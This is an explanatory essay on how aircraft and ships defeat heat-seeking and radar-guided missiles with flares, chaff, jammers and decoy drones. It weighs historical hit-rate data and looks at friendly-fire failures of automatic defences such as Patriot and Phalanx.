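The spokes also help to reject sunlit clouds, which can be far brighter than an aircraft. Each spoke is about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft, so the opaque and clear spokes alternately block and expose the whole image. A cloud's image covers several spokes at once. As an opaque spoke covers one part of the cloud, a clear one uncovers another, and the total radiation getting through hardly changes. An electronic filter that passes only signals near 1,000 cycles a second then removes most of the cloud's signal. Because the disk distinguishes objects by the size of their images, it cannot reject a flare, which looks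 as small as the aircraft.

### What a flare has to do

When a flare and an aircraft are both in view, the detector adds their signals, and the telescope turns until the combined flicker disappears. It then points between the two, closer to the brighter one. If the flare is r times as bright as the aircraft and both images are near the centre of the disk, the telescope settles r / (1 + r) of the way from the aircraft to the flare. For a flare four times as bright, it settles 80% of the way.

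As the flare drops back, the aircraft's image moves towards the edge of the disk. An image's signal grows with its distance from the centre up to a point, then weakens. Once the aircraft's image passes that point, its signal fades and the telescope follows the flare. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a target after launch, so an aircraft that has left the field of view is usually safe.

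White gives four conditions that a flare must meet to defeat a missile with no counter-countermeasures. Jackman (2011) simulated shoulder-fired missiles in *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University. The earliest type illustrates these conditions, with a field of view 1.9° wide and a telescope that can turn at 6° a second.

- The flare must be brighter than the aircraft at the wavelengths the missile detects. Jackman's standard flare was about 40 times as bright as a small jet seen from the front, but at most five times as bright from the side, where the whole exhaust plume is visible.
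- It must reach this brightness while it is still close to the aircraft. At 1 km, a 1.9° field of view is 33 metres wide. If the telescope is centred on the aircraft, a flare that brightens only after it is more than 17 metres to one side is already out of view.
- It must burn until the aircraft has left the field of view, or the missile will return to the aircraft. Jackman puts the necessary burn time at around four seconds. Flares that lasted only one second sometimes went out with the aircraft still in view, mostly when the missile approached from behind.
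- It must not separate from the aircraft faster than the telescope can follow. A flare moving away at 100 metres a second across the line of sight moves at 5.7° a second when seen from 1 km, which this missile can just follow, but at 11.5° a second from 500 metres.

A flare has to meet all four conditions from every angle and at every speed and height, and it has to fit in a small tube. The US Navy's most common size is about 15 cm long and 3.6 cm across. A flare that small can outshine a jet engine only if it is much hotter. Conventional flares burn magnesium and Teflon, which produces a stream of glowing carbon particles. The reaction doesn't need oxygen from the air, so height and speed hardly affect its temperature. But because flares are so much hotter than engines, missile designers had a way to recognise them.

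### The two-colour test

Hotter objects emit more radiation at every wavelength, but the increase is greatest at short wavelengths. A missile that measures two infrared bands, or "colours", can therefore estimate a source's temperature. Planck's law gives the brightness L of an ideal emitter at wavelength λ (in µm) and temperature T (in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273):

L ∝ 1 / [λ⁵ (e^(14,388/λT) − 1)]

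The ratio of brightness at 2.2 µm to brightness at 4.5 µm is then

(4.5/2.2)⁵ × (e^(3,197/T) − 1) / (e^(6,540/T) − 1)

This ratio is about 6.7 for a flare at 2,300 K (35.8 × 3.02 / 16.17) and about 0.85 for an engine part at 900 K (35.8 × 33.9 / 1,431).

| Source | Temperature | Brightness at 2.2 µm relative to 4.5 µm |
|---|---|---|
| Engine part | 900 K | 0.85 |
| Cooler decoy | 1,000 K | 1.2 |
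| Flare, by Jackman's estimate | 2,000 K | 5.6 |
| Hotter flare | 2,300 K | 6.7 |

A missile could, for example, reject every source with a ratio above 2. Burning more of the same material would not help the flare, because it would raise both measurements by the same factor. Real missiles measure bands instead of single wavelengths, and the air absorbs some wavelengths more than others, but the gap between 0.85 and 6.7 is large enough to allow for these differences.

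Comparing ratios works only if the missile can measure each source separately. If it cannot, Jackman notes, it can try to cancel the flare's signal instead. If the missile subtracts 15% of its 2.2 µm signal from its 4.5 µm signal, a 2,300 K flare disappears, however bright it is, while the engine part keeps 87% of its 4.5 µm signal. But the subtraction works well only for the flare it was designed for. A 2,000 K flare keeps 16% of its 4.5 µm signal, so one that began ten times as bright as the engine part at that wavelength would still be almost twice as bright afterward.

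A very strict test might also reject a real aircraft because of sunlight reflected off it. The sun is much hotter than any flare, and its reflected light dominates an airframe's appearance at the shorter wavelengths.

Designers responded to two-colour sensing with decoys whose spectrum was closer to the aircraft's. At 1,000 K, a decoy's ratio is 1.2, which is below a threshold of 2, so the seeker accepts it. At 900 K, the ratio is the same as the engine's. But cooler material is dimmer. At 4.5 µm, a surface at 900 K emits about one eleventh as much as the same area at 2,300 K, so the cooler decoy needs about 11 times the area to be equally bright.

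Pyrophoric material, which reacts with oxygen in the air, lets a small tube produce a decoy with a large area. Jackman describes decoys that release many thin pyrophoric wafers, which form a large warm cloud. White says that pyrophoric decoys are typically less intense than ordinary flares, and that their intensity depends on height and airspeed. They can protect aircraft with weaker signatures and supplement hotter flares on others. Spectral flares emit in selected bands to match an aircraft's emissions without being at the same temperature.

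### Sudden brightness and mixed salvos

A flare has to brighten quickly, so a missile can also use a sudden rise in brightness as a clue. White considers this clue too weak to identify a decoy by itself, but the missile can use it to trigger another test.

Jackman simulated one way a missile could respond to a flare. When the signal rose suddenly, the missile stopped tracking, swung its telescope 1° forward along the aircraft's path for half a second, then resumed tracking. Flares slow down rapidly in the air, so by then the flare had often dropped out of view behind the aircraft. The method worked when the aircraft was crossing in front of the missile, but it helped little from directly ahead or behind, because the flare and the aircraft stayed almost in line.

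Flares that brighten more slowly can avoid triggering the response, but they may leave the field of view before they outshine the aircraft. White therefore recommends them mainly at longer ranges and alongside other decoys. Manufacturers also make flares with a streamlined shape or a small rocket motor. These keep up with the aircraft for longer and may still be in view after the telescope has swung forward.

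It is hard to make one flare that defeats every missile. It should be hot enough to outshine the engine but cool enough to pass the two-colour test, and it should brighten fast enough to capture an early missile but slowly enough that a later one does not reject it. When White was writing, crews also had no system in service that could identify the type of missile approaching, because heat-seekers emit nothing that reveals their type. Aircraft therefore release different decoys together and in succession. A combination that fails when the missile is 10,000 feet away may work at 2,000 feet, because the angles between the aircraft and its decoys change as the missile approaches.

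### Jammers that point the wrong way

A jammer stays on the aircraft and flashes an infrared source at the missile. Flashes at about the disk's rotation rate can cause the missile to lock on to them and turn away from the aircraft (Kopp, 1989, *Optical Warfare*). The jammer makes the real target appear to be in the wrong place, whereas the noisemakers of the Second World War gave the torpedo another object to chase.

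To mislead the missile, the jammer's flashes have to reach the disk during the half of each turn when the film covers the aircraft's image and the detector normally receives no flicker from it. Flicker at this time makes the aircraft seem to be on the opposite side of the disk, so the telescope turns the wrong way and, if the jammer is strong enough, spirals off the target.

The jammer gets no information about the timing of the missile's disk, so it has to sweep through a range of flash rates. For part of each sweep, its flashes coincide with the aircraft's own flicker and strengthen it. A jammer therefore usually makes the aircraft detectable from further away, and White warns that a weak jammer may be worse than none.

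Suppose, for example, that the jammer is as bright as the aircraft. Because the film blocks half of the jammer's radiation, its false signal is only half as strong as the aircraft's, so the missile still turns towards the aircraft. But when the two signals coincide, the total brightness doubles. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so a missile could detect the aircraft from up to 41% further away if the air absorbed nothing, and the area from which it could lock on would double. The jammer gives the pilot no benefit to offset this, although the extra distance matters only if the missile has enough fuel to cover it.

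Unlike flares, a strong jammer didn't run out, and it could run all the time, so it didn't need warning of a launch. Jammers such as the American ALQ-144, which produced flashes from heat sources, were highly effective against early missiles.

Missile designers responded with conical scanning, in which the telescope points slightly to one side and sweeps its view in a circle. If the aircraft drifts off centre, it is out of view for part of each sweep, which is when the jammer would need to send its misleading flashes. This makes jamming impossible in theory, but a strong enough source can scatter some radiation into the telescope from outside its view, and jamming can disturb the missile's flight enough to cause some misses.

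In American live firings in the early 1970s, a target drone with a jammer caused 17 conical-scanning Redeye missiles to miss. An 18th, fired with the jammer switched off, hit. The firings were convincing evidence that jammers worked against the Redeye, but they were misleading about other missiles. The Redeye used shorter wavelengths, at which a jammer can more easily outshine an aircraft, and the wide misses came from an overloaded circuit that only the Redeye had. Later conical-scanning missiles missed less often and by smaller distances.

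Jamming these missiles required much more power in the right direction, which a laser could provide. White's example heat-source jammer covers every horizontal direction and 30° vertically. Concentrating the same power into a beam 1° wide would make it about 14,000 times as intense. However, lasers produce little power at the wavelengths the missiles use, and the aircraft must detect the missile and keep the beam on the missile's telescope. White expected missile designers to respond with "home-on-jam", which makes the missile steer towards the jammer.

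### Relying on a launch warning

Laser jammers have narrow beams, so they need a warning system, which the older jammers did not. Most flares have the same weakness. A crew can release them continuously over a dangerous area, which White says is highly effective but uses a great many flares, or wait for a warning and risk releasing them too late.

The warning receiver also acts on a signature. It looks for a small, hot source that brightens rapidly and stays at a nearly constant bearing, as an approaching missile does. Cities contain many sources that can cause false alarms. If the receiver releases flares automatically, each false alarm uses some up, and a typical US Navy dispenser block holds only 30. An opponent could in principle fire cheap rockets to empty the dispensers before launching a real missile.

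Missed warnings are more dangerous, because even an effective flare is no help if it isn't released in time. Jackman reports that shoulder-fired missiles hit two large American transport aircraft, a Globemaster in December 2003 and a Galaxy in January 2004, although both had missile defence systems. Reports suggested that the position of the sensors, or the aircraft's height and manoeuvres, might have been responsible.

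### How far an aircraft can hide its heat

Reducing an aircraft's infrared signature shortens the distance at which a missile can detect it. It also makes decoys more effective, because halving the aircraft's brightness doubles the brightness of every flare relative to it. Kopp describes engines mounted so that the airframe hides their hot ends, and exhaust cooled until carbon dioxide and water vapour in the air absorb its brightest wavelengths over a fairly short distance. The missile may then be able to detect the aircraft only from a narrow range of angles, usually behind and above.

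These gains become harder to extend because, in clear air, each halving of the detection distance requires a 75% cut in the remaining brightness. Air friction also heats the skin of a fast aircraft. White estimates the skin temperature as T₀(1 + 0.17M²), where T₀ is the air temperature in kelvin and M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At 0.9 times the speed of sound in air at 250 K, the skin would be about 34 degrees warmer than the air, even with the engines perfectly hidden.

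Paint that emits less infrared reflects more of it, because for an opaque surface the two proportions add up to one. Such paint may make a warm aircraft less visible in the shade but more visible in the sun. Visibility also depends on the background. In infrared pictures shown by White, taken about 20 seconds apart, the same aircraft is bright against the ocean, almost invisible over mixed vegetation and bare ground, and dark against warm terrain. No single temperature or coating would match all three backgrounds.

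Missile designers made heat suppression even less effective by moving to longer wavelengths, at which cooler parts of the aircraft and its exhaust are visible. This allowed missiles to attack from the front and sides. It also made flares and jammers harder to design, because high intensity is more difficult to achieve at those wavelengths.

### Tests without a real hit

Live firings are expensive and therefore rare, so engineers usually test flares against captive seekers, which are real missile guidance units mounted in a van or under an aircraft. A captive seeker is pointed at a real aircraft and its flares in a real sky, but the test cannot reproduce a missile's rapid approach because the seeker does not fly towards the target. A computer simulation can reproduce the approach, but its results depend on how accurately it models the missile, the aircraft and the flares.

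Jackman's simulations used a generic small jet flying straight at 200 metres a second, 1 km above the ground. A missile attacked from 240 positions, at ten distances in each of 24 directions. The jet released either no flares or a pair when the missile was about 1.5 km away. The table shows the share of positions from which the missile did not pass within 2 metres of the jet.

| Simulated missile | Escapes without flares | Escapes with flares |
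|---|---|---|
| One colour, spinning disk | 19% | 100% |
| One colour, conical scan | 11% | 100% |
| Two colours, spinning disk | 23% | 38% |
| Two colours, conical scan | 20% | 34% |

The two-colour test made flares much less effective. They saved the aircraft in only about a fifth of the cases in which a two-colour missile would otherwise have hit. The escape rates in the last column are higher because they include some escapes that would have happened without flares. However, both two-colour versions missed undefended aircraft somewhat more often than the one-colour versions did. Swinging the telescope forward after a sudden rise in brightness was less effective than the two-colour test, but it still cut escapes from 100% to 53% for the spinning disk and 47% for the conical scan.

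Releasing flares at around the moment of launch, instead of waiting for the missile to approach, could restore much of their value. In most of the cases that Jackman examined in detail, an aircraft that did this always escaped. The main exception was a large transport aircraft facing the two-colour, conical-scanning missile. But a crew cannot know when someone on the ground is about to fire. Releasing a pair of flares every two seconds would cover most cases, and at that rate a transport carrying 300 flares would run out in five minutes.

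Unexpectedly, when the two-colour, conical-scanning missile attacked the jet from behind, flares with a quarter of the normal intensity protected the aircraft better than standard ones. Jackman thinks this was probably because the missile's test depended on intensity and was designed to reject the standard flare, so it failed to reject the dimmer ones, even though they are poorer decoys by White's first condition.

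These percentages are not chances of survival in combat. The aircraft never manoeuvred, and Jackman modelled the missiles from public information and doubts that a real two-colour missile works in quite the same way. Chemring Countermeasures, which makes flares, funded the research and developed the software. It has little to gain from the finding that flares performed poorly against two-colour missiles, but it might benefit from the finding that aircraft should release more flares earlier. The comparisons between missiles are probably more reliable than the individual figures.

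### Missiles that form an image

Imaging missiles replace the single detector with an array. The missile can then measure objects separately, instead of reacting to their combined signal, and compare their size, shape and movement. In 1989 Kopp found little public information about jamming such missiles and could only guess at methods, such as using flares to draw the tracking away, flashing lights at the wingtips to make the missile's aim waver, or overwhelming the detectors with a bright laser.

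By 2012 White expected imaging missiles to be the hardest for decoys to defeat, perhaps requiring flares and jammers together. Pyrophoric wafers are one response, because they produce warm clouds with a visible size instead of a single hot point. In *A Surface-to-Air Missile Equipped with a Tracking Based ECCM Techniques*, Yurttaş (2013) designed a simulated missile to reject spectral flares as well as ordinary ones. It combines an image in two infrared bands with checks on area and movement, so matching the aircraft's colours alone might no longer be enough to fool a missile.

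It is harder to judge how well current imaging missiles resist decoys, because governments keep the important details secret. The missiles' designs suggest that decoys now have to copy more features at once, but don't reveal a success rate in combat. Cost has slowed the adoption of imaging missiles. Jackman notes that the United States cancelled an imaging version of its shoulder-fired Stinger missile in 2001, and describes good enough arrays and fast enough image processing as extremely expensive at the time.

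### Whether time and cost decide

White concludes that all missiles "can (eventually) be countered" and that every countermeasure can eventually be defeated too, so what matters is the time and cost of putting the next change into service. Past exchanges, including those over the two-colour test and conical scanning, support this conclusion. But it is nearly impossible to disprove as a prediction, because "eventually" sets no time limit.

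Afghanistan in the 1980s is White's main example of a side that responded too late. The country's terrain forced Soviet troops to rely on helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The United States first helped the Afghan resistance obtain Soviet-designed SA-7b missiles, which had no counter-countermeasures and were easy to defeat with flares. In 1986 it began supplying the Stinger. White writes that heavy losses then drove Soviet aircraft to fly at night or at high altitude, where their bombing was less accurate, and that this loss of air support contributed to the Soviet withdrawal in February 1989. The Soviet Union meanwhile sped up its work on flares and fitted dispensers to its aircraft.

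Historians dispute how many aircraft the Stinger shot down and how much it influenced the withdrawal, and White gives no figures for losses. The claim that the missile changed how pilots flew is easier to accept than the claim about the war's outcome, since governments can have many reasons for leaving a war. Even with few hits, a missile can have a large effect if it keeps pilots too high to support troops on the ground, and a flare that arrived two years later gave those troops little help.

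Information about the missile matters as much as time and money. White is confident that engineers can always design a decoy to defeat a missile, but this depends on their knowing how it works, and the details of many newer missiles were unknown. Even with a decoy for every missile, a pilot would not know which missile was approaching. Old missiles also stay in use, so an aircraft has to carry defences against them as well as the latest designs. Jackman cites estimates of more than 500,000 shoulder-fired systems produced worldwide, with about 6,000 outside government control and early ones selling for as little as a few thousand dollars.

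Successive moves also need not stay equally difficult. Each new feature that a missile checks is another that a decoy must copy while still fitting in its tube, and matching an aircraft in every respect would mean building something close to another aircraft. Each test added to the missile, in turn, may make it reject some real targets. Either side could reach a point where the next countermeasure is possible but impractical.

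Some missile designs make it easier to counter new flares. A later version of the Stinger has a reprogrammable processor, so its operators can change how it rejects decoys without replacing the hardware. Aircraft crews facing it may have to develop, test and load a new kind of flare in response to a software change.

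## Radar-guided missiles and automatic air defences, from 1967

In October 1967, Egyptian patrol boats fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said. Three hit and sank the ship, killing 47 of its 250 crew. The attack surprised the crew, who never fired the ship's guns. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) lists this attack as the first of its kind.

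A Styx missile, unlike a heat-seeking one, transmits radio pulses and steers towards whatever reflects them, so a ship can protect itself by creating a false reflection.

### Echoes and chaff

The missile's radar, or seeker, measures distance by timing the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo from a ship 9 km away returns after 60 microseconds. Once the seeker locks on, it accepts only echoes that come from about the same direction and arrive close to the expected time. This time window, the range gate, follows the ship and excludes coastlines and other vessels. But it doesn't identify the ship, so the missile can home in on any strong reflector inside the gate.

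The strength of a radar echo depends on the object's size, shape, orientation and electrical properties. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that a conducting rod half a wavelength long resonates with the radar and reflects especially strongly. Chaff uses this effect with a cloud of thin metal or metal-coated strips, cut to about half the wavelength of the enemy's radar, or about 1.5 cm for a 3 cm wavelength. On average, a randomly oriented strip reflects about as much as an area of 0.15λ², where λ is the wavelength. At 3 cm that is 1.35 square centimetres, so it would take 7.4 million strips to match a ship with an echo equivalent to 1,000 square metres, if no strip hid another.

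A crew can fire chaff before the missile locks on, so that its seeker finds the cloud first (distraction), or afterwards, to draw the range gate off the ship (seduction). Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, puts the speed of the French Exocet missile at around ten miles a minute, with a seeker that switches on about five miles from the target's expected position. That leaves about 30 seconds for seduction. If the gate is 300 metres deep and stays with the cloud while the ship sails away along the missile's line of approach at 30 knots, the ship needs about ten seconds to leave the gate. Chaff that opens less than ten seconds before impact is therefore too late.

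### Latakia and Baltim, October 1973

After the *Eilat* sank, the Israeli navy built small missile boats armed with Israel's own radar-guided missile, the Gabriel. CIMSEC's *Orit* gives the Gabriel's range as about 11 nautical miles and the Styx's as about 24. An Israeli boat therefore had to cross about 13 nautical miles within range of the enemy before it could fire its own missiles. At 35 knots, this would take about 22 minutes against a stationary opponent.

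The Jerusalem Post's *Navy* describes how an electronics officer, Herut Tsemach, designed a defence against the Styx missile without having seen one. Tsemach tried to imagine what a Soviet engineer would have put in it, and proposed using chaff and a jammer. The jammer would measure the wavelength and pulse rate of the missile's radar and send back similar pulses to drown out the real echo or create false ones. An active seeker's transmissions give an opponent some of the information needed to fake its echoes.

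On the night of 6 October 1973, five Israeli boats met a Syrian force off Latakia. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the Israeli plan was to let the Syrians fire at maximum range, deceive the incoming missiles, and keep closing. The Syrians fired eight Styx missiles, all of which missed. The Israelis fired 11 Gabriels and scored six hits. They sank five Syrian vessels in the battle, three of them missile boats.

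Two nights later, off Baltim in Egypt, four Egyptian boats fired 16 Styx missiles from about 25 miles and fled, and again none hit. The Israelis chased them and sank three with 12 Gabriels. Schulte counts 47 Styx missiles fired over the whole war, with no hits, and 50 Gabriels, with 19 hits on warships.

### What Schulte's hit rates can support

Schulte collected all the combat firings of anti-ship missiles he could find, from 1967 to 1992, and sorted the targets into three groups. Defenceless targets, mostly merchant ships, had no means of stopping or deceiving a missile. "Defendable" targets had the means but did not use them, because of surprise, inattention or a fault. Defended targets used guns, missiles, chaff, jamming or manoeuvre.

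| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% |
| Defendable | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% |

The half hit is a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat. Schulte also reports that deception defeated the entire salvo whenever an alert crew used it. Shooting missiles down was much less successful, with one confirmed case.

The fall from 68% to 26% looks like the effect of defending the ship. But the third group mixes very different missiles and opponents.

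| Missiles fired at defended targets | Fired | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styx, 1973 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| Gabriel, 1973 | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| All others | 24 | 13 | 54% |

Excluding the 47 Styx missiles fired in 1973, the hit rate against defended ships is 43%. All 47 were fired at one navy, which had designed its defences specifically against the Styx. Some might have missed even without those defences. In 1970 Egypt fired four Styx missiles at the *Orit*, an undefended fishing boat about a third the size of an Israeli missile boat, and none hit it directly. Schulte thinks Egypt was testing whether a missile designed for large ships could hit small ones.

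The claim that deception always worked rests on six incidents and 27 missiles. Three occurred within six days in 1973. Schulte notes that accounts of a fourth, the 1982 Exocet attack on the carrier HMS *Invincible*, differ on whether guns or chaff stopped the missile. Even if all six were independent successes, the true success rate could be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.61⁶ is about 0.05).

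Besides using chaff, alert crews have usually detected the missile earlier than surprised crews and are already jamming, turning and shooting. In 1973 gunfire brought down three missiles, though many of the officers involved believed that electronic deception had diverted them, or would have. The results are good evidence for the whole set of measures against the Styx, but they don't show how much of the effect came from chaff.

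The 91% figure has a similar weakness. Iraq and Iran's attacks on oil tankers account for 53 of the 63 firings and 52 of the hits. Schulte counted 5.5 hits from the other ten missiles. He also found that missiles had become more dangerous to defended ships since 1982, with nine of 20 hitting (45%). Five of those nine were American missiles that hit a single Iranian patrol boat, the *Joshan*, in 1988. Without those five, the rate is 27%, about the same as for the whole period.

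Wills (2022) adds four later cases. Missiles hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* in 2006 and the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in 2022, and neither ship used its defences. In 2016, missiles hit the unarmed former US Navy vessel *Swift*, and soon afterwards the American destroyers *Mason* and *Nitze* defended themselves successfully. These outcomes fit Schulte's pattern, but Wills warns that much about all four cases remains unclear.

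In a 2024 article for the Center for Maritime Strategy, Wills added the Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea from November 2023 to March 2024. He estimated a hit rate of 2% to 5% for defenceless ships, based on two hits among 40 to 70 merchant ships attacked, and zero for warships. The rate for defenceless ships is far below the earlier 91%, but Schulte counted missiles, whereas Wills counted ships. Many of the merchant ships also had foreign warships nearby to protect them, unlike most tankers in the 1980s, and Wills describes most of the missiles as old designs or home-built. He considers the data insufficient for a firm conclusion about either missiles or defences.

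### The loss of *Atlantic Conveyor*

Schulte's tables list the same two Exocets twice, once as a successful deception by the frigate HMS *Ambuscade* and once as hits on another ship.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired radar-guided missiles at a British carrier group. The British government told Parliament that the ships had taken standard protective measures, including chaff (Hansard, 1983). The missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship at the edge of their search area. The attack killed 12 people and destroyed the ship's cargo, including ten helicopters.

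Brooks, who had served aboard as an officer, reconstructed the attack from the inquiry report, ships' logs and witnesses. *Ambuscade* fired three rounds of distraction chaff, and the carrier HMS *Hermes* fired seduction chaff. The missiles probably locked on to one of these clouds briefly, passed through the chaff and smoke behind *Ambuscade*, and began a new search with two large ships ahead. *Hermes* had turned its bow towards the missiles to reduce its radar echo, while *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship with no chaff, was turning side-on.

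The missiles came from a bearing of 310°, so *Atlantic Conveyor* should have steered 130° to put its stern towards them. According to the inquiry report, *Hermes* instead ordered it onto 040°, exactly side-on. Brooks guesses that someone garbled an instruction to turn 40° to port from the existing course of 170°, which would have put the ship on 130°. *Modelling the Argentine Exocet Attack of 25th May 1982*, a shorter account of Brooks's research, also considers whether *Hermes* deliberately used the ship as a spare target. The British commander, Admiral Woodward, denied this and said he would have countermanded the order.

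The reconstruction depends partly on memories collected about 30 years or more after the event. Brooks and Woodward disagree about which ship the pilots aimed at, but both describe the missiles seeking a new target after passing *Ambuscade*'s chaff. An Exocet that passes through a chaff cloud still has fuel, a warhead and a working seeker, unlike a torpedo that has run down its battery chasing a noisemaker, so chaff can save the ship that fires it while endangering one beyond it. A fleet has to consider where a missile will go next and give every large ship some way to avoid being the strongest remaining radar echo.

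### Missiles that home on the radar itself

A radar also reveals its position to anyone with a suitable receiver. An anti-radiation missile steers towards the source of the transmissions, usually to destroy a radar that guides an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. Distance favours the attacker because the missile receives the radar pulse directly, while the radar relies on an echo from the aircraft. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth but the missile's signal only to a quarter.

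The simplest defence against an anti-radiation missile is to switch the radar off, which left early versions with no signal to follow. Later ones store the radar's last known position and continue towards it, so the crew also has to move, which takes time even with a mobile launcher. Switching off also prevents the radar from guiding the defenders' own missiles, so the attacker benefits without hitting anything.

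During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian crews kept their radars off for much of the time, transmitted briefly and moved often. NATO fired hundreds of anti-radiation missiles, yet most of Serbia's mobile missile batteries survived. The anti-radiation missiles destroyed few radars for the number fired, but they helped to keep the radars silent when NATO's aircraft were overhead. The Serbian batteries shot down only two piloted NATO aircraft in some 38,000 sorties. NATO still had to escort its strike aircraft until the end of the campaign, and fear of the surviving missiles helped to keep its pilots flying high, as the Stinger had done to Soviet pilots in Afghanistan.

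Radar emissions can mislead a pilot as well as a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired on an American Patriot battery, a ground-based air defence system. No soldiers were injured. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought the radar was Iraqi (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*).

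### Defences that fire automatically

A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, so navies and armies have built defences that can fire without waiting for an operator. One is Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun on American warships. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired at a group of ships shelling an island off Kuwait, and the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff. The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* describes how a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the *Missouri*, and one went through a bulkhead into an empty berth, but nobody was hurt.

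The Department of Defense calls this a malfunction but does not explain what went wrong. If the chaff echo met the gun's firing conditions, the gun may have worked as designed. During the attack on *Atlantic Conveyor*, six British anti-aircraft missiles from *Invincible* exploded near *Hermes*. Brooks thinks *Invincible* had fired them at chaff from *Hermes*. In both cases, a decoy meant for enemy missiles probably triggered a friendly defence.

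In 2003, the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft without any decoy being involved. Its main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. On 22 March it shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. An official British summary quoted by The Register (2004) says that Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18, and the two shootings killed three aircrew.

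The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. That design and training would have suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the about 60 Patriot units deployed had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

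Two wrongful shootings in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of one in 20,500. But Patriot made only nine correct engagements, so two of its 11 known targets, or 18%, were friendly. To bring the expected share down to 1%, it would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. Friendly traffic alone raised the share of wrongful engagements much as decoys do, at no cost to an enemy.

The board recommended giving operators more control. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) went further and advised crews to operate Patriot manually. Manual operation would give them time to consider an aircraft's height, speed and route, but the delay might be fatal in a large missile attack. Operators also need information from outside the battery, and the board found that Patriot units were often poorly connected to other radars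 and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

### What a coded reply proves

The British government and the Defense Science Board also blamed the system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. With this system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar operator sends a coded radio question to an unknown aircraft, and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically returns the right answer.

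Early identification signals were easy to forge. In 1939 the US Navy mounted metal rods on a rotating pole aboard a destroyer to make the ship's radar echo grow and shrink in a recognisable pattern, but anyone could build the same device. Mode 4, the encrypted mode in use in 2003, relied on secret keys. Its interrogation signal began with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 that carried encrypted data. A friendly aircraft replied only to signals with a valid code, sending three pulses that could start after any of 16 delays.

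If the correct delay depends on the question and the key, an enemy who guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on each attempt, but only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right four times in a row. A recording of an old exchange works only until the key changes. IFF is much harder to forge than heat or a radar echo because the signature depends on a secret as well as on physics. However, someone has to distribute the keys, protect them and replace them on time. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some front-line units found this such a burden that it interfered with their training.

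A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't reliably identify an enemy. The aircraft may be neutral, or it may be a friend with a broken transmitter, an outdated key or equipment that the pilot has switched off. Several American pilots said they switched theirs off over Vietnam because they feared that a query from either side would trigger a reply that gave away their position.

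Given the traffic over Iraq, a missing reply was weak evidence that an object was an enemy missile. If 98% of friendly aircraft replied correctly and no enemy missile did, 820 of the 41,000 sorties and all nine missiles would fail to reply, so about 99% of the silent objects would be friendly. The real reply rate may well have been lower. According to the Army briefing, tests in the region had already shown that too few aircraft could be positively identified.

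How a defender treats an aircraft that does not identify itself depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Around an aircraft carrier, the US Navy assumed in wartime that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show otherwise, because one successful attacker could disable the carrier. Defenders of a large area could assume that an unknown aircraft was friendly, since other defenders behind them might stop it if it was hostile. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders forbade Patriot crews to fire at aircraft. The crews shot down no friendly aircraft, although many flew through their zones, but they also contributed almost nothing to defence against enemy aircraft.

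Mode 5, a newer IFF mode, has stronger protection against known weaknesses. Replacing IFF is slow because a new mode helps most when nearly everyone has it. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, a 2014 report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), still recorded deficiencies when Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system sent Mode 5 queries.

### Cheap decoy drones over Ukraine

A decoy can also succeed by using up ammunition. Since 2024 Russia has sent decoy drones towards Ukraine alongside attack drones based on the Iranian Shahed. The best-known decoy, the Gerbera, is made largely of foam and plywood. Some decoys carry a reflector that makes their radar echo look like a larger drone's. Press reports in late 2024 put decoys at around half or more of the drones launched, though the share varies from raid to raid. Air-defence crews can't safely ignore suspected decoys, because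 some carry small warheads.

A Gerbera costs roughly $10,000 by common estimates, while a Patriot interceptor costs several million dollars. A defender should also count the damage an armed drone would do, so comparing prices alone can mislead. If an interceptor costs c, hits with probability k, and a share p of the approaching drones are armed, then stopping one armed drone costs c / (pk) on average. The table uses assumed prices and hit rates.

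| Interceptor | Cost per armed drone, no decoys | Cost per armed drone, half decoys |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million missile, 90% hits | $4.4 million | $8.9 million |
| $5,000 interceptor drone, 50% hits | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Recognising every decoy would halve the cost in either row. Switching to the cheaper weapon cuts the cost by a factor of more than 400, even though it misses half the time and the crew still can't tell which drones are armed.

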